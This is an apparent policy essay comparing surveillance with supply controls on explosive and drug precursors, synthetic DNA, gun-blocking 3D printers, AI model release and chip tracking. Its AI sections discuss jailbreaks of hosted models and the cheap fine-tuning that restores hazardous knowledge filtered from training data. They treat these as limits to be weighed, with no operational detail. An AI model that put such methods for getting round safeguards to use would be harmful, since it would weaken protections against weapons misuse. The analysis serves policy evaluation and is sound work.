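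In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that debates about surveillance focus too much on how much privacy to give up for a given amount of security, and too little on technology that could reduce that loss of privacy. His main example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Opening the bag would reveal everything else inside. A sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb, and if the dog never makes a mistake, the officer opens no bags without bombs. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

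Garfinkel suggests that software could do the same for data by examining records and showing an official only the suspicious ones. Its makers could test its error rate, which is hard to do for an individual officer's hunches. It would also have no personal motive to misuse the records, unlike the intelligence staff who have spied on former partners.

Cryptography might even remove the need to collect the records. Suppose the same person robbed three banks, and police want to know whose phone was nearby each time. Police traditionally collect tens of thousands of people's records from the nearby phone masts and compare them. A technique called secure multiparty computation can instead reveal only the names that appear in all three sets, while the phone companies' data stays encrypted. Garfinkel believes that the Estonian government has used a similar method to find tax fraud without seeing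 companies' private accounts. In the invented country, officials could use the technique to find people who had bought both the machine and some unusual material needed for the weapon, without learning anything about other customers.

This would greatly reduce what officials learn about innocent people, but it would do less to prevent mistaken searches. A dog is useful because it is accurate, and encrypting the sensor data in the invented country would not make the remote screening more accurate. Officials would still search the same innocent households.

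A more private surveillance system would not necessarily stop people from giving up lawful activities. The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study could not know whether an official would ever see what they read, so any who stayed away did so because of what they had heard about surveillance in general. Greater privacy would reassure such people only if they believed the government's account of how the system worked.

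Garfinkel has a partial answer to this. Officials can use a method called a zero-knowledge proof to show the public that they are still following an approved procedure, without revealing details that would help people evade it. That could also expose a quiet change of purpose, such as an instruction to look for cannabis growers as well as weapon-makers. It could not stop a legislature from approving the change openly, and adding a new target to existing sensors and software would be much cheaper than building a new system.

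## Comparing controls on the sale of materials and machines

Asking a customer for identification at a shop is less intrusive than searching their home. If seller checks like this prevent much of the danger, officials can justify home searches only by the danger that remains. At the necessity step, an assessor should therefore compare searches with the best available seller checks rather than with doing nothing.

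Suppose the maker of the bench-top machine starts checking its customers, and the checks eventually keep the machine from 80% of the people who would attack with it. The table shows the effect of these checks in the invented country, and the added effect of searching the 109,400 flagged homes. The last column applies if attackers without a machine use ordinary workshop tools instead, which succeed half as often.

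| | Refused attackers give up | Refused attackers use workshop tools |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year with no controls | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths a year with seller checks | 20 | 60 |
| Deaths a year with seller checks and searches | 1 | 50.5 |
| Searches per extra death averted | 5,758 | 11,516 |

Without seller checks, officers needed 1,152 searches to avert each death, or about 2,300 if attackers could fall back on workshop tools. The checks make each search a fifth as useful but no less dangerous. People who can deceive a careful seller may also be good at hiding from sensors. If the screening found only 20% of them, and the rest gave up, searches would avert four deaths a year, or one for every 27,350 searches.

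Seller checks also take far less time than searches. If the maker sells 1,000 machines a year and spends half an hour on each customer, the checks take 500 hours, compared with 2.2 million officer-hours for the searches. But the checks do nothing about the 10,000 machines already in homes, so it could take many years to keep 80% of attackers from getting one. Officials would have a better case for searches in the meantime, unless a register of existing owners would work nearly as well.

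The 80% is invented, and real controls on explosives, drugs, DNA and 3D printers give some idea of whether it is realistic.

### Chemicals for home-made explosives

Many home-made explosives are made from ordinary household and farm products, which regulators call precursors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using certain precursors above set concentrations. Member states may license individuals to have some of these chemicals at somewhat higher concentrations. Applicants must show that they need the chemical, and the authority considers whether a weaker product would do, how they will store the chemical and whether they have a criminal record.

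Sellers do most of the enforcement. They must check a private customer's licence and identity at every sale and write the amount sold on the licence. A business customer must state its trade and what it will use the chemical for. Sellers keep these details for 18 months, and inspectors or police can ask to see them.

Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain the intended use or who wants an unusual quantity. The reporting duty also covers a second list of chemicals that anyone may buy. A report gives police a particular person to investigate, so good checks by sellers can supply the individual suspicion that a warrant requires.

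There is little evidence of how many attacks these rules prevent. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. These attacks happened even though an earlier, looser EU regulation had applied since September 2014. But nobody knows how many other plotters gave up because a shop refused to serve them.

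At least 16 EU members prohibit private purchases outright, while eight have some form of licensing, according to the European Commission's list. A complete ban would be hard to defend as necessary if the licensing countries suffered no more attacks than those with bans, but attacks are too rare for a reliable comparison. The Commission has been evaluating the regulation and held a public consultation on it in 2025. Its plan for a revision refers to shortcomings found in the evaluation, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*.

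The 2018 US National Academies report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* compared a ban on retail sales to the public, a licensing scheme, a registry of purchases, and voluntary measures alone. A ban does most to keep the chemicals from attackers, but it also keeps them from gardeners and hobbyists. A registry lets harmless customers keep buying, but it stops an attacker only if somebody reads the entries in time. The report's committee did not choose between the options because it lacked the data to weigh their costs and benefits. It recommended more support for voluntary measures and a more rigorous analysis before the government imposed any new mandatory controls.

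These controls can fail when an attacker poses as a legitimate business. Before he killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, Anders Breivik set up a farming company, which allowed him to buy fertiliser for his bomb. The current EU regulation counts part-time farmers as professional users, however small their land, if they can show a need for the chemical. This is fair to small farmers, but sellers cannot easily tell whether a farm is real.

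Norwegian customs had passed Breivik's name to the security service months earlier, because he had bought a small amount of a chemical from a Polish supplier. Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, criticised the security service in 2012 for its slow handling of the tip. As with the laboratory in Reedley, the authorities already had a lead and did not follow it up, so a power to search more homes would not have made them read it sooner.

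### Precursors for illegal drugs

Economists have measured the effects of precursor controls much better for drugs, because they have records of thousands of drug prices, arrests and hospital visits. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had apparently supplied more than half the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

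The shutdown was sudden, so the researchers could compare the months before and after it with little risk of confusing its effects with slower changes in drug use. They combined the government's records of drug purchases and seizures with Californian data on hospital admissions, treatment, arrests and drug tests of people in custody.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

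The disruption faded as producers found other sources. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within 18 months. Even so, closing two companies kept many people out of hospital for more than a year, without officers having to search any users' homes.

Later controls applied to ordinary customers. From the mid-2000s, American states and then the federal government made pharmacies move certain cold medicines behind the counter, limit how much each customer could buy, check identification and keep a log. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), by Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg, compared states that adopted such rules at different times. It found that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug.

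The likely explanation is that the laboratories that closed were small, while large producers, many of them in Mexico, supplied most users and did not buy their ingredients in American pharmacies. The rules still did some good, because home laboratories catch fire and poison residents. But counting laboratories would have made the policy look far more successful than it was. Officials could make the same mistake with the bench-top machine if they count refused customers instead of attacks.

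Producers can also switch to chemicals that the law does not yet list. The EU added nine drug precursors to its controls from 18 September 2026, after assessments by its drugs agency, the EUDA (2026). Regulators will have to keep adding chemicals to the list as long as chemists can find new routes to the same product.

A lone attacker would find it harder to adapt to controls than the methamphetamine trade did. Drug producers have customers, money and professional smugglers, and they recovered because others could profit from replacing the lost supply. Somebody who wants to build one weapon usually has none of these advantages. But a 5% failure rate matters little in controlling a drug market, whereas a single failure may be enough to allow a mass killing.

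### DNA made to order

Researchers who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A careful company uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and has a specialist review any match. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. A university laboratory that studies a pathogen may receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a private address.

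Many of the largest gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members account for roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity by its own estimate. A few dozen firms can therefore screen most orders without anyone visiting a laboratory. But an attacker needs only one firm that doesn't screen. Screening costs money, so careful firms risk losing business to careless ones.

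In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues, in a team led by Microsoft scientists, reported in *Science* on whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI design tools had rewritten. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. The software recognised the natural proteins but often missed the redesigned versions. The team told the developers about the problem, and they fixed their software before the paper was published. The fixed versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to still work.

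The result is encouraging because central screening improved quickly. A handful of developers fixed a weakness for most of the industry within months, faster than officials could have retrained thousands of home inspectors. The remaining 3% is still a concern, as are new design tools that nobody has tested the software against. Checks on the customer do not depend on recognising the sequence, so they provide some protection when the software fails.

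At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every firm selling synthetic DNA to screen its orders. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, subject to approval by the European Parliament and the member states.

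Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could make checks on orders irrelevant. The American framework, the British guidance and the Commission's proposal all cover them. A manufacturer can vet the buyer before delivery and can also build the machine to screen each sequence before printing it. Vetting happens only once, so it does little if the buyer resells the machine. Built-in screening lasts as long as the machine works, but the machine then examines every sequence its owner prints in a private laboratory.

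### Printers that refuse to make guns

New York has adopted the same idea for 3D printers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), requires "blocking technology" that checks every file before printing and stops the job if the result would be a gun or an illegal gun part. Its definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a solid block.

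The state may keep a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. The check on the printer would compare each customer's file with the library. Because the library would be a large collection of dangerous files, the statute forbids anyone with access from publishing or misusing it. The statute also creates offences for sharing gun files, but the check would apply even to people who have never had a gun file.

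Officials must convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to issue rules. The ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). This adds up to about three years, so the ban should start in 2029. But if the experts decide the technology is not feasible, officials need not issue any rules until the experts change their minds.

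This feasibility condition is a sensible precaution because it requires the state to test suitability before burdening anyone. Its value depends on who is in the group and whether outsiders can examine the group's reasoning. EFF objects that the law does not require the group to work in public or to protect consumers.

Legislators made California's version, AB 2047, much weaker. The June draft would have banned sales of printers without the technology starting in December 2029, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). It would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators later dropped the fixed deadlines and the new crime.

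The governor approved the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), on 26 September 2026. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. Even if a standard exists at the first check, the ban might not begin until mid-2030. If none exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

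Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, calls the law "effectively neutered". He predicts that ASTM will never publish a detection standard because he considers reliable detection impossible. He may be right that ASTM won't publish one, but a standard does not have to require perfect detection. The June draft expressly prohibited officials from requiring software that never misses a gun file.

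Supporters think the technology is nearly ready. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a manager at Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, calling geometric search "mature". Supporters also point to people who cannot lawfully buy a gun and print one instead. According to Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the Californian bill, police in San Jose arrested a teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A printer that blocked gun designs might well stop a 15-year-old, though it would not stop an expert.

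Many makers and security specialists expect the check to fail. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares it to copy protection on music and films, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Owners have often defeated such protection, and once one skilled person finds a method, others can copy it. EFF argues that unskilled users could likewise download designs that experts had altered to pass the check. Even Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

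The check could also block a lot of harmless work, because pipes and wall hooks can resemble gun parts. Suppose people in one state print 10 million objects a year, 1,000 of them gun parts. Software that catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 950 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects. Blocking a wall hook is much less serious than a mistaken search, but schools and small manufacturers would still need a quick way to appeal.

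The possible benefit is hard to estimate. Police across the United States sent federal authorities about 92,700 suspected home-made guns for tracing between 2017 and 2023, and linked them to 1,692 homicide-related offences, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Those figures include guns made from kits as well as printed ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites an estimate that American civilians already have 433.9 million guns. Many people who couldn't print a gun could steal one or buy one illegally instead, so printers add less risk than the number of printed guns suggests.

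### Scanning inside a private machine

A check at the shop ends when the customer leaves, but New York's check would continue after the sale and examine every file the printer's owner tried to print, even though the state has no individual suspicion of that owner. This makes it closer to remote monitoring than to a seller check. "We don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal," the electronics company Adafruit objected in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*.

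How intrusive the scanning is depends on where it takes place. If the printer or the owner's computer compared each file with the library and then deleted the result, nobody else would learn anything. This would resemble Garfinkel's sniffer dog, except that the scan would raise many false alarms. But EFF says that many printers have too little computing power to scan files themselves. Manufacturers could make customers upload their designs to a remote server, which would put an inventor's unpatented design on somebody else's computer. They could also tie each printer to approved software on the owner's computer, but the printer might then become useless if the manufacturer went out of business.

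The New York provisions on blocking technology neither require a printer to report a blocked job to the police nor prohibit manufacturers from keeping customers' files. The law should settle both points. A rule that files stay on the owner's equipment and that the software keeps no record would preserve most of the benefit while intruding much less on privacy.

The library could also expand beyond firearms. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, reports that there are no current plans for this, but describes fears that officials might add protest items or that companies might demand protection for their spare parts. The statute's definition covers only guns and gun parts, so officials would need new legislation to add anything else.

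The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw little conflict between the June draft and the right to bear arms, because the draft regulated the sale of machines. But it called a limiting device on machines with many other uses "a new step", unlike ordinary gun control. It was also unsure how courts would apply the constitutional protection of free speech to this kind of software.

### When controls on supply work

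Control is easiest when there are few suppliers. Closing two companies disrupted the American methamphetamine market, and a few dozen firms make most of the world's synthetic DNA. Explosive precursors pass through far more shops and websites, so the EU has to train sales staff and rely on their judgement. It is already late to control 3D printers. Decker estimates that more than 3 million exist worldwide, and hobbyists can build their own from standard parts. An assessor should count the sources that would remain after a rule took effect, including second-hand sales and foreign websites.

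The capability also has to depend on something that attackers cannot easily replace. Drug producers recovered within 18 months because they found other supplies, and somebody who cannot print a gun can often get one elsewhere. Attackers who want a particular virus have fewer options if they cannot grow it from an existing sample and no company will make its DNA. For a new technology, the most useful research may be asking engineers how long a determined person would need to work around the missing part. An 18-month delay could be worthwhile if police used the time to find the people attempting this.

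Sellers also need to be able to recognise misuse. A farm ordering fertiliser is normal, but a request for the DNA of a dangerous virus from somebody with no laboratory is suspicious in itself. When harmless and dangerous buyers order the same product, the seller has to judge the customer and risks refusing people because of their name or accent. A licence with published criteria and a right of appeal, which the EU regulation requires, is fairer than leaving that decision to each shop.

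The bench-top machine meets only some of these conditions. One manufacturer sells the standard model, so it could check every new buyer cheaply. But two of the ten dangerous people in the invented city built their own, and others could use workshop tools. Hobbyists and attackers order the same model, so to keep out 80% of attackers, the manufacturer would need another clue, such as a customer who also buys the unusual material that the weapon requires. If the suppliers of that material had to report such purchases, officers could investigate a few named people instead of searching 109,400 homes.

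## Comparing controls on AI models and chips

An AI developer that hosts a model on its own servers can check its customers, as the maker of the bench-top machine can, and can even switch the model off for all of them. It loses this control once it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), because nobody can recall the copies that people download.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The statement describes one of them as a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. Officers didn't have to visit anyone to cut off access. A government couldn't cut off access this way to a model whose weights have been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the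 Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls on such models work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control at publication.

In the invented country, AI advice that makes attacks 1.4 times as likely to succeed adds 40 deaths a year to the 100 expected without it. Suppose one home in ten has downloaded a model that gives this advice. If officers searched all one million homes and deleted every copy, they would prevent at most 40 deaths a year, or one for every 25,000 searches. The owners could also download the model again the same day. A developer that never published the weights would prevent the same 40 deaths without any searches, if attackers could not get similar help from another model.

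### Removing hazardous material from training data

The least intrusive control is to filter the training data before anybody has the model. Developers can leave documents on dangerous subjects out of the text they use to train a language model, so that the model never learns the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the full collection and the others on filtered versions. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and kept those it classified as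 harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions related to such threats but harmless in themselves. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The owner of an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing material through further training, called fine-tuning. A few hundred steps can usually undo the safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text.

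The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the dangerous text can also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

The protection is also cheap to remove. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of those 10,000-step runs costs about $50 in computing. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. At the largest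 size, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and performance on some other families was almost unaffected. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $79 at most.

An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But protein sequences are available in public databases, so filtering is probably less effective for specialised biology models than for language models.

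Developers may be able to make the knowledge more expensive to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. At 20 times the cost, the $79 run would come to about $1,600, roughly a twentieth of the price of one H100. That would discourage a casual user but not somebody who had already spent months planning an attack.

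Filtering is still easy to justify, because a harmless owner loses only access to some specialised knowledge and nobody watches what they do. If it kept the model's help from three-quarters of attackers in the invented country, it would avert 30 of the extra 40 deaths. Many developers already filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies had not published precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. Legislators could require those details and an outside test before a developer publishes a model.

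### Hosted access and identity checks

A developer that hosts a model can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and control who uses it. Anthropic offers Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, so the developer can remove that part for the public and keep it for trusted users. The developer could then check users' identities and give a vaccine researcher answers that it would refuse to give an anonymous customer.

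Hosting reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Like New York's check on 3D printers, this amounts to remote monitoring of every customer, although a company holds the records rather than the state. The safeguards are also imperfect, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet block every "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get round them. But when Anthropic finds one, it can change the model for everybody, which is impossible with downloaded copies.

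The June order restricted access by nationality, which is a crude form of identity check. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Such checks would be a poor way to prevent misuse, since they would exclude harmless foreign users but not Americans planning an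 attack.

The department probably acted under a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. The law lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The government did not publish the order or its reasons.

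Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had seen the jailbreak used only to find minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government offered no public evidence against its account. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

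The government first allowed access for selected partners, then lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The order would probably have failed a proportionality test, because a government that keeps its evidence secret cannot show that a narrower measure would not have worked. But the mistake, if it was one, was easy to reverse, and customers lost the use of two models for less than three weeks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

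### Staged release

Developers can also give a new model to a few trusted users before everyone else. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers can use the same model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

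The Trump administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. Commentators in Lawfare doubt that reviews with unknown standards will reliably improve safety. They also warn that focusing on release misses the dangers of models that companies use internally.

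Staged release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can undo the publication of weights. A developer could host a model for several months, watch how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. American courts might limit a government's power to require this. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

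One country's delay in releasing open-weight models may not achieve much. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese. He also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. China might restrict releases too. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

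### Tracking chip sales

Chips are easier to control than model files because nobody can download one and very few companies can make them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for about 28,000 clusters of 16 chips.

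The government has since tightened the rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for data centres that provide significant remote computing to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

Congress is also negotiating a Chip Security Act, which would require some way to tell whether exported chips have been diverted. One option is location verification, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses as a way to detect smuggling. Another is on-site audits, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived.

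These measures apply to exporters, foreign buyers and data centres. A family with a powerful gaming computer would not notice them.

### The draft agreement on chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, has proposed much stricter controls. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China.

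The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not be controlled. To enforce these limits, governments would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely, or the government might buy them.

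The cluster limit follows from how long training would take:

days of training = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second × 86,400)

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. Scher and colleagues assume a less precise format that doubles this speed, but also that training uses only half the chip's capacity, so the two assumptions cancel out. Sixteen chips would then take 7.3 days to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one. The table gives their figures for other cluster sizes and how soon they want governments to find each cluster.

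| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to monitored threshold | Time to banned threshold | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time the owner could finish a banned training run. These deadlines are targets that no government has tried to meet. Scher and colleagues expect the largest data centres to be easy to find, because satellites can see them and they use as much power as a small city. They write that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips "may start to become quite difficult". To find those, governments would rely more on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who come forward, undercover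 operations and monitoring of the black market. Scher and colleagues list no method for finding a single chip.

Electricity records might help officials find the smallest clusters, though Scher and colleagues do not propose using them for clusters that small. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them running constantly would use about 8,200 kilowatt-hours a month. That is nearly three times the threshold the Sacramento police used to look for cannabis growers. Officials who searched for clusters this way would flag many of the same innocent households. A single H100 would use about 510 kilowatt-hours a month, too little to stand out.

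### How a lower threshold leads into homes

The limit of 16 would not work for long if research continued. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. To maintain the same control, governments would have to reduce the permitted cluster size just as quickly. The next table applies that rate to the invented country, with invented numbers of homes.

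| Years after the agreement | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Homes above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1,000,000 |

The limit falls below a single H100 after about two and a half years. By the fourth year, it is about the capacity of a high-end gaming card. If each search took 20 officer-hours, checking the million homes would take about 11,000 officers a year. A sudden advance could lower the limit sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the "transformer" design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would cut the limit from 16 chips to about two.

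Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor home computers. They doubt that it is possible and consider it "certainly not morally desirable". They concede that the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. To stop it from falling much further, they would ban conducting, teaching or publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and suggest interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. These measures would heavily burden free inquiry, but they would affect far fewer people than searching every home with a gaming computer.

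Even a fully enforced agreement would leave existing open-weight models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". They estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 operations to train GPT-OSS-120B, five times the threshold for their proposed ban. That model runs on one H100, and the agreement makes no provision for finding single H100s.

The agreement would forbid modifying older models with more than 10^23 operations, but an attacker could restore dangerous knowledge with far less computing. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 400 times less than the amount that would require monitoring. The agreement might slow the arrival of more dangerous models but would do very little to stop people from misusing the models they already have.

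### Restricting access or building defences

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments should keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious people. The policy researcher Helen Toner summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. Supporters call this non-proliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons.

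Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks a lasting version of the plan would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, which always need enormous resources, and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, which needs fewer resources over time. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land comes under scrutiny because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

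Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $1.2 million after four years and $140,000 after six. A control on large clusters would then no longer prevent a small group from training such a model. Nobody would need to train one if a developer had already published a comparable model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and developed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. To keep an AI capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted ones, and eventually research. One cheaper training method could defeat all these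 restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences.

Both essays instead recommend preparing society to withstand attacks, for example by repairing software in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing vaccines that protect against many viruses. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that they also obstruct beneficial uses.

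Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that powerful tools for finding software flaws have been free for years, and that defenders came to rely on them. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, where a company can repair a flaw as soon as it finds one. It is much weaker evidence about biology, because a laboratory cannot get a vaccine to everyone that quickly.

Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, with biological weapons as a possible example, may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools for a time. Falling training costs make this worse by giving more people those tools sooner. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, defenders have very little time. By contrast, New York's law on 3D printers is likely to take about three years to reach its first sales ban. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves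 describe the US government as bad at the ordinary policymaking that their approach requires.

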